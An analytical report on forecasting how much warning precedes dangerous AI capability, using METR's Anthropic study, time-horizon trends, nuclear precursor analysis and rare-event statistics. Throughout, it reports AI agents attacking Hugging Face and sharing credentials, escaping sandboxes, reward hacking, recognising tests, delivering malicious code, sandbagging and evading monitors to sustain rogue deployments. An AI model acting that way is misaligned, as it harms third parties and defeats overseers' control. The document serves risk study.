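The likely cause is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when nobody can define success exactly, or when results take months. Choosing a research direction has both problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

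These weaknesses affect the thresholds differently. An AI could greatly speed up research while humans choose the direction, so poor judgement may not prevent dangerous capability from arriving soon. Outlasting a determined response is closer to the work that models still do badly, because the other side adapts and a mistake may not show up for weeks.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying AI progress at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

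The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, it ranges from 1.1 times Anthropic's earlier pace, which would be barely any speedup, to 2.9 times. It falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make the single-jump explanation much harder to believe.

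Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

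Cotra, who did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, considers it more important than the Hugging Face attack. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mainly argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers' work by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each originally contributed 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If compute still contributes 1 and the total doubles to 4, better methods must contribute 3.

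Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery depends equally on researchers' labour and on this experimental compute:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute doesn't change, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at a rough figure of 10. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

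The same calculation shows how imprecise the measurement is. Ignoring the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.1 times requires only 1.4 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 1.4 times requires 3.2 times as much and a speed-up of 2.9 times requires 23 times as much. METR's range therefore includes both a modest help to researchers and something close to a complete change in how a laboratory works. The staff reports support the upper half of the range, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

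Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration requires overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Meeting it would not mean that AI could do the research without people. In documents for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

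Faster research may not lead quickly to the higher thresholds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence. The twofold speed-up counts against the strongest form of the argument that a shortage of computing power will hold research back. A shortage could still become decisive later, when there is far more AI labour than experiments for it to work on. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster after full automation even if it does not keep accelerating, and thinks society could not cope with that either.

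### Why capability does not arrive all at once

The abilities that dangerous capability requires will probably mature at different times, so T_dang, the arrival of "the first AI with dangerous capability," may not be a single date. A model's standing can differ even between closely related skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

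Skills are uneven within a single field too. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If a plan needs a task that GPT-5 always fails, GPT-5 can't complete the plan on its own, however high its average success rate. Identity checks were such an obstacle when RepliBench appeared. An AI can therefore seem most of the way to a threshold for years, then cross it when one missing skill improves or a person supplies it.

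T_dang could also differ between companies using equally capable models, because an agent that can maintain a covert deployment at a company with weak defences might fail at one with strong defences. Cotra's forecast of a lasting rogue deployment is conditional on security for this reason. A company can also bring this threshold closer by connecting its models to more of its systems.

Groups complicate measurement further, because METR's time horizon describes one agent working on one task. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into some system. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

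1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

If that agent tells the others, all 1,200 gain access, much as happened with the Hugging Face credentials in July. However, copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so this calculation overstates the benefit of using many agents. The benefit is also much smaller if one failed attempt alerts the defenders. Using many agents helps most with search, where only one of them has to find the answer.

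Overpowering institutions would require most of these skills together, as well as persuasion, planning against intelligent opponents and some way to use physical force. Researchers can test a few of these abilities. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that recent reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier ones. But shifting opinions in an experiment is far from controlling a government, and no test covers the full combination.

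### Ability or access?

Many sceptics doubt that test scores reveal much about this last threshold. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A highly capable system can do very little without money, accounts or legal authority. People must give it that access, and organisations usually do so slowly, with reviews, audits and rules about who may sign what. On this view, a more capable AI becomes dangerously powerful only if institutions allow it.

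*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports part of this case. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that by September the best models would be 80% reliable on 26.7-hour tasks. Naam calculates that this task length is 133 times the one for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which puts the real lengths at about 12 and 9 minutes.

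Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation. Under the simple curve used earlier, METR's measured 27 hours at 50% reliability becomes just under 7 hours at 80%, which is still about 34 times the OpenAI figure. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could lower the measured reliability considerably, since even a much better AI would fail them. Naam also criticises Anthropic for publishing too little to make the same comparison.

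Other critics think companies use stories about powerful AI to avoid blame. In a 2026 essay in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender argue that the summer's hacking incidents were essentially security failures, and that calling a model "out of control" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right that companies choose what their agents can reach, but a company that chooses badly still exposes other people to whatever those agents can do.

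The main reply to the sceptics is that companies are granting the access. METR's finding that agents had the opportunity to start small rogue deployments depended on permissions that companies had already given them. If Anthropic's staff get ten days' work done in one, much of that work passes through AI, and checking all of it closely would lose much of the benefit. Competition pushes other companies to grant similar access. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI companies also run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do, so what customers see may be a poor guide to what the models can do inside the companies.

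The argument about access is much stronger for some thresholds than for others. Limits on access offer little protection against a rogue deployment inside an AI company, because many agents already work on the company's own computers. Automating research requires the company's cooperation, which it has strong commercial reasons to give. An AI's survival outside the company depends partly on others, such as cloud providers that check who is renting their machines. Governments and armed forces have far more ways to withhold control, and being excellent at programming doesn't automatically get an AI past them. But they can also decide to hand over control, and that decision can take effect in a day without any improvement in AI, so trends in test scores wouldn't predict it.

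## Which methods could put a number on the gap, and what do they give?

Trends in test scores are the easiest evidence to convert into months, but they can't predict when a government will decide to hand control to AI. Other estimates could come from nuclear regulators' methods for analysing near misses, from the statistics of rare events, or from asking forecasters. None of these gives the gap directly, and each needs a figure that nobody has measured well.

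### Extrapolating the time horizon

Let H be the best time horizon today, H* the time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous, and D the doubling time. If the doubling time stays constant:

time left = D × log₂(H*/H)

The November figures from Kinniment and colleagues give an H of 27 hours and a D of 3.6 months. H* is a guess, so the table shows results for a working week, a working month and a working year. It also shows results for the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. The last two columns add the time that had already passed by November, starting from March 2025 in one column and July 2026 in the other. In March 2025 it was already public that models knowingly reward hacked, and in July 2026 OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

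| Dangerous time horizon | Time left, 3.6-month doubling | Time left, 7-month doubling | Gap from March 2025 | Gap from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2 months | 4 months | 22 to 24 months | 6 to 8 months |
| 167 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months | 29 to 38 months | 13 to 22 months |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months | 43 months | 42 to 63 months | 26 to 47 months |

The choice of threshold changes the time left about elevenfold, while the choice of doubling time changes it only about twofold. Starting from the older event adds the 20 months that have already passed to every gap, so the longest gap is only three times the shortest instead of eight times. This makes the estimate look more precise, but the range is 41 months wide in both columns.

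The 27-hour time horizon is for public models. If a company has an internal model three months ahead at the current pace, that model's time horizon is already about 48 hours, which is past the lowest threshold in the table. The same head start would only shorten the time to reach the 2,000-hour threshold from 22 months to 19. METR has examined unreleased models at Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders have to guess how large the head start is.

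Nobody has shown which time horizon is dangerous, and researchers can't agree on the right one even for a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. Four months earlier, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo was lowering his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, that change alone brings the milestone forward by more than six months.

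### How solid is the trend?

The doubling time seems to be the best-measured part of the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were less stable. People differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would shift the estimated date of reaching any fixed threshold by about 4.3 months in either direction.

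Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models were past this easier range by March 2025, so some of the progress in the older trend was easier to achieve. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples seem to be about equally hard, which supports extrapolating from 27 hours, provided that much longer tasks follow the same pattern.

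A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of programming, machine learning or computer security work. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI at 80% reliability. Naam also argues that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Even if it doubled every 3.6 months, a 12-minute horizon would take more than 27 months to reach a 40-hour threshold.

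The doubling time may not stay constant either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A 3.6-month doubling time still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by November.

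Cotra worries about the opposite, that AI could speed up AI research and the faster research could produce AI that speeds it up further. A naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. In a milder case, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 2,000-hour threshold is about 17 months away instead of 22. METR found that steady exponential growth fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that rises towards infinity, but those data predate the recent speed-up.

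Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to tell a change of trend from noise. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, with one model already at about 12 hours, she thought these predictions were much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by then, but it is a reason to be careful about revising a forecast after one surprising model.

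Another option is to extrapolate something with a clearer end point. Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2, that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months, and that replacing the programmers requires an uplift of 20. Then:

time left = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

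That gives May 2028, counted from August 2026. This is a better method for predicting automated coding, because people can say roughly what uplift would make programmers unnecessary. It doesn't help much with the gap unless automated coding is itself the danger.

### Measuring how near a near miss was

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s. They wanted to know how often a reactor core would suffer severe damage. This had hardly ever happened, but they had thousands of reports of smaller failures.

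On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve. The plant had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, at nearly full power. The valve leaked for more than two hours and about half the core melted.

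The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme a few months after that accident. A precursor is an event that could have been part of a chain leading to core damage. Analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that all the remaining safeguards protecting the core would also have failed.

They do this with an event tree. It starts with a fault, such as the loss of cooling water, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relief valve has stuck open. If operators overlook the leak one time in five, and in one in four of those cases have also turned off the emergency pumps, the chance of core damage is:

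0.2 × 0.25 = 5%

The calculation changes slightly if a safety system was broken but nothing else went wrong. Suppose a backup pump is out of order for 30 days, and the chance of a fault that requires it in that time is 8%. If the remaining systems would fail to handle that fault 1% of the time, the broken pump adds about 0.08 × 0.01, or 8 in 10,000, to the chance of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the threshold for a precursor as about one in a million and for a significant precursor as one in a thousand. The stuck valve in the example would be at 50 times the higher threshold.

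Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They studied 529 in detail, classed 169 as precursors, and found 52 of these significant. By combining the probabilities, they estimated that severe core damage would occur between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years, or once every 3 to 8 years with 70 reactors running.

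According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high, so it is less certain than its narrow range suggests. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate, and the preface raises the question of whether anyone could say if such an accident should be expected every 4 years or every 100.

Most of the precursors added little to the summed probability of core damage. According to the NRC, one fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975. The same could easily be true of AI. The 698 incidents that users posted on X may together be weaker evidence of danger than the single attack on Hugging Face, so the number of incidents could fall while the risk rose.

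### What AI lacks for the same calculation

An analyst could start an event tree for the Hugging Face attack. The agents' isolation failed, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them in time. The remaining safeguards were that the agents did little to hide from people and depended on computers OpenAI could switch off. The analyst would next multiply the chances that agents hide successfully, that they find computers of their own, and that they then cause a catastrophe. If each chance could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the product is between one in a million and 2.7%.

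Reactor engineers could do better because they knew how their machines worked. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that the first event trees covered just four kinds of initial fault, and that analysts built separate trees for events that didn't fit. Physics limits the ways a core can overheat. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways AIs could overpower people, and any list would leave out strategies that only a more capable AI would think of.

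The analysts also had failure rates, which they calculated by dividing the number of times a safety system had failed by an estimate of how many times a plant had needed it. For AI, the equivalent denominator would be the number of times agents had tried to get out of a sandbox, including failed attempts. Companies may have some of these figures, but they mostly publish the successful escapes. The calculation also includes human error, since about 38% of the significant nuclear precursors involved it. The three early signs that OpenAI's staff saw but did not fully act on are a first, very small sample for estimating a failure rate for people.

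US law made plants report failures of safety systems, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant, so hiding a failure is difficult. Even so, the NRC did not finish analysing the precursors of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. Old failure rates remain useful for reactors, which run for decades with much the same equipment, but a rate for last year's AI model may be badly wrong for this year's. An AI agent, unlike a pump, can also look for weaknesses in the next safety system. An agent that has got past one barrier is probably better than average at getting past others, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent underestimates the chance of a catastrophe.

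Even a perfect version of this calculation would not give the gap, because it estimates the chance of disaster per event, which is only loosely related to when a disaster will happen. In the Davis-Besse example, if the 5% were right and plants had one such event a year, the expected wait for core damage would be 20 years. The actual wait was 18 months, which could mean that 5% was far too low or that people were unlucky.

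The method seems more promising for a small rogue deployment inside an AI company. The steps are easier to list: agents get permission to start other agents, the monitoring misses them, and staff fail to respond to any alerts. A company could measure how often its defences fail at each step by staging attacks on itself. People could check the resulting number for this earlier threshold, but could infer little from it about the end of civilisation.

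### Bounding the rate of something nobody has seen

Some kinds of event have never appeared in public, such as a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control without anyone staging the opportunity. If researchers run n independent tests and never see a behaviour, they can still put an upper limit on how often it happens. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

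p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, researchers who see no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If they see none in 3,000 tests, they can be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%.

These limits are much weaker than they sound, because companies run their models so often. At a rate of 0.1%, a million uses would produce 1,000 cases. To be 95% confident that the behaviour happens less than once per million uses, researchers would need three million tests in which it never occurred. If they had those results, and models had 100,000 real opportunities a month, the first case could be expected no sooner than about 10 months away. This method estimates when a new kind of event will first occur, and so the earliest it could become public, but it gives no information about T_dang.

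In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will misbehave on each prompt, either by repeating the prompt many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. This gets more information from a small number of tests than recording only whether the model misbehaved, because a prompt that fails to produce bad behaviour in one attempt may do so once in 10,000. With enough prompts, most of the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

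Jones and colleagues found a pattern in those highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability for the worst prompt typically found among n prompts. Each time n increases tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor. They fit this relationship to the ten worst prompts in a test and extended it to a much larger number of prompts.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts would typically produce the behaviour 0.01% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 would do so 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying the logarithm by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 2.1% for 100,000 and 5.4% for a million. A company that had seen no misbehaviour in 1,000 single attempts could therefore learn that, with a million users, some would probably write prompts that caused it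 about one time in 20.

The method worked fairly well. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk that a model would give out dangerous information across 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The researchers also tested whether models would seek power, avoid being shut down or move their own weights elsewhere. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under those instructions. When the small test contained no misaligned choice, the method's predictions of how often such choices would appear were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, while a simpler statistical method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

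An error of a factor of 11 is good for this kind of problem, but it leaves a wide range of possible waiting times. If the forecast wait for the first case is one year, the true wait could be anywhere from about a month to more than a decade. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choice between two written answers may not match what it does with real tools, and their forecasts never went beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test.

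### When tests and real use differ

These estimates, including those from the rule of three, assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Jones and colleagues say they studied only changes in the number of prompts, not in what the prompts are like.

Evaluation awareness can invalidate this calculation. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 3,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, the proportion AISI found for an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in one of its tests. If suspicion makes the model behave well, only the other 120 tests are informative, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If the model recognises every test, the 3,000 clean results provide no upper limit.

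A new model can also behave very differently from the previous one. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 60%. More testing of Opus 4.8 would not have revealed the rate for Mythos 5. Tests of a single agent would have missed most of what happened in July, when agents joined an attack that others had begun.

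Testing on samples of real work would remove part of the problem. A company could replay its own past tasks with a new model before releasing it, which is close to what Jones and colleagues suggest. This would miss tasks that people attempt only because the new model is more capable, and those may matter most.

### Asking forecasters

Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit into any formula, but most published forecasts about warning shots are not about the gap.

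Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, once made a rough estimate of the chance that warning shots would save humanity if it was otherwise heading for disaster. Lifland multiplied four numbers:

- a 75% chance of at least one warning shot
- a 50% chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan ready for it
- a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
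- a 5% chance that the plan makes the difference

The product is 0.66%, which Lifland considered high for a single way of reducing the risk. If the attack on Hugging Face counts as a warning shot, the 75% becomes 100% and the product rises to 0.88%. Revising the 5% could change the product by far the most, and Lifland called that number a quick gut-level guess. None of the four numbers is a length of time, although a longer gap would presumably raise the second and third.

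The Forecasting Research Institute's study of conditional trees asked experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction if certain earlier events happened, and how likely if they didn't. The institute wanted to find the events that would be most informative about the risk. The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one.

That doesn't show that warning shots are bad for humanity. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and dangerous AI causes extinction 10% of the time. Suppose a warning shot happens 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is harmless. If the public doesn't respond, the risk of extinction is 8% after a warning and 2% without one. If people respond to the warning and halve the risk, the warning has helped, but extinction is still twice as likely after a warning (4%) as without one (2%).

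The result also deserves little weight, partly because only four to six experts answered each question. The study defined a warning shot narrowly, as AI taking administrative control away from people, and excluded events defined by deaths or damage. In a separate project, the institute asked about a series of warning shots that killed many people or caused great damage. Participants already worried about AI said such events would make them less worried about extinction, mostly because they expected society to respond. Many of the same people took part in both studies, so the different definitions probably explain much of the difference in results.

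Forecasts of capability are more common, and they have changed quickly. In August 2026, Lifland's median date for automated coding was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. By 10 November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). That is a harder milestone than automated coding, so Lifland's forecast had moved at least about two years earlier in under three months. In the group's most aggressive model, the amount of acceleration they took METR's study to imply had less than a 4% chance.

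The forecasters were right to change their minds when they saw strong evidence. But an expert's date that can move by two years in a few months can't support a precise estimate of a gap that may be shorter than two years.

### Why two forecasts do not make a gap

Subtracting a forecast date for the first public event from one for the first dangerous AI can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap if the two forecasts are treated as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the first public case of a model copying its weights comes in 2027 and dangerous AI in 2028. If it is slow, the dates are 2031 and 2035. The forecaster is therefore sure there will be a warning, either one or four years ahead. Someone who sees only the two separate forecasts and treats them as independent will pair a public case in 2031 with dangerous AI in 2028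 a quarter of the time, and conclude that there is a 25% chance of no warning.

Forecasters would have to give both dates together, or answer a question about the gap itself. Cotra's forecast of a lasting rogue deployment within six months comes close, because it starts soon after a public event and names a threshold. It might be better to ask how likely it is that, if a company confirms a model has copied its weights outside the company's control, an independent evaluator will judge within the following year that AI agents can keep a rogue deployment going against a determined shutdown effort. METR already makes this kind of judgement, so forecasters could find out whether they were right, although the evaluator may not recognise the danger until well after T_dang.

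### Which measurement would help most

The next table starts from a dangerous time horizon of 167 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which give a gap of 9.5 months. Each row changes one assumption. The conversion to real work uses Naam's comparison, in which estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability. The six-month lead for internal models is an invented upper limit, and the disclosure lags come from known cases.

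| What is uncertain | Values tried | Result | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous | 40 to 2,000 hours | 2 to 22 months left | 20 months |
| How benchmark tasks compare with real work | The same, or 33 times shorter horizons | 9.5 to 28 months left | 18 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | 9.5 to 18 months left | 9 months |
| Error in today's time horizon | 2.3 times too long or too short | 5 to 14 months left | 9 months |
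| Disclosure lag for a new kind of event | 10 days to 7 months | Gap shorter by up to 7 months | 7 months |
| Lead of internal models | 0 to 6 months | 3.5 to 9.5 months left | 6 months |

The ranges depend on the values chosen, and the range in the third row would widen if the doubling time kept shrinking. Still, it would be hard to choose plausible values that put the threshold far from the top.

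One kind of experiment could narrow the first two rows together. AISI or a company could build a closed copy of a company's network, tell AI agents to keep a hidden deployment running there, and have a skilled security team try to find and remove it. Repeating this with older and newer models would show how survival time increases with time horizon. If a model with a 5-hour horizon lasted ten minutes and one with a 27-hour horizon lasted a day, researchers could estimate the horizon needed to last a month. The test would measure hiding from people directly, so researchers wouldn't have to guess how it compares with programming tasks. Because the agents would be told to try, the result would depend much less on propensity, though a model could still underperform on purpose.

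This test would settle the threshold only for a lasting rogue deployment. Nobody could safely run the equivalent test for overpowering a government, so the range in the first row will stay wide for that threshold.

After that, the most useful step would be to time more people on long tasks, which would reduce the error in the estimates of today's horizon and its doubling time. METR could do much of this by paying more professionals, although a task that takes a month is expensive to time even once. For kinds of event that the public has not yet seen, the next most useful step would be to estimate the disclosure lag better.

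The lead of internal models is at the bottom of the table, but it would be the easiest item to fix, because every company knows when its staff began using each model and could publish the date.
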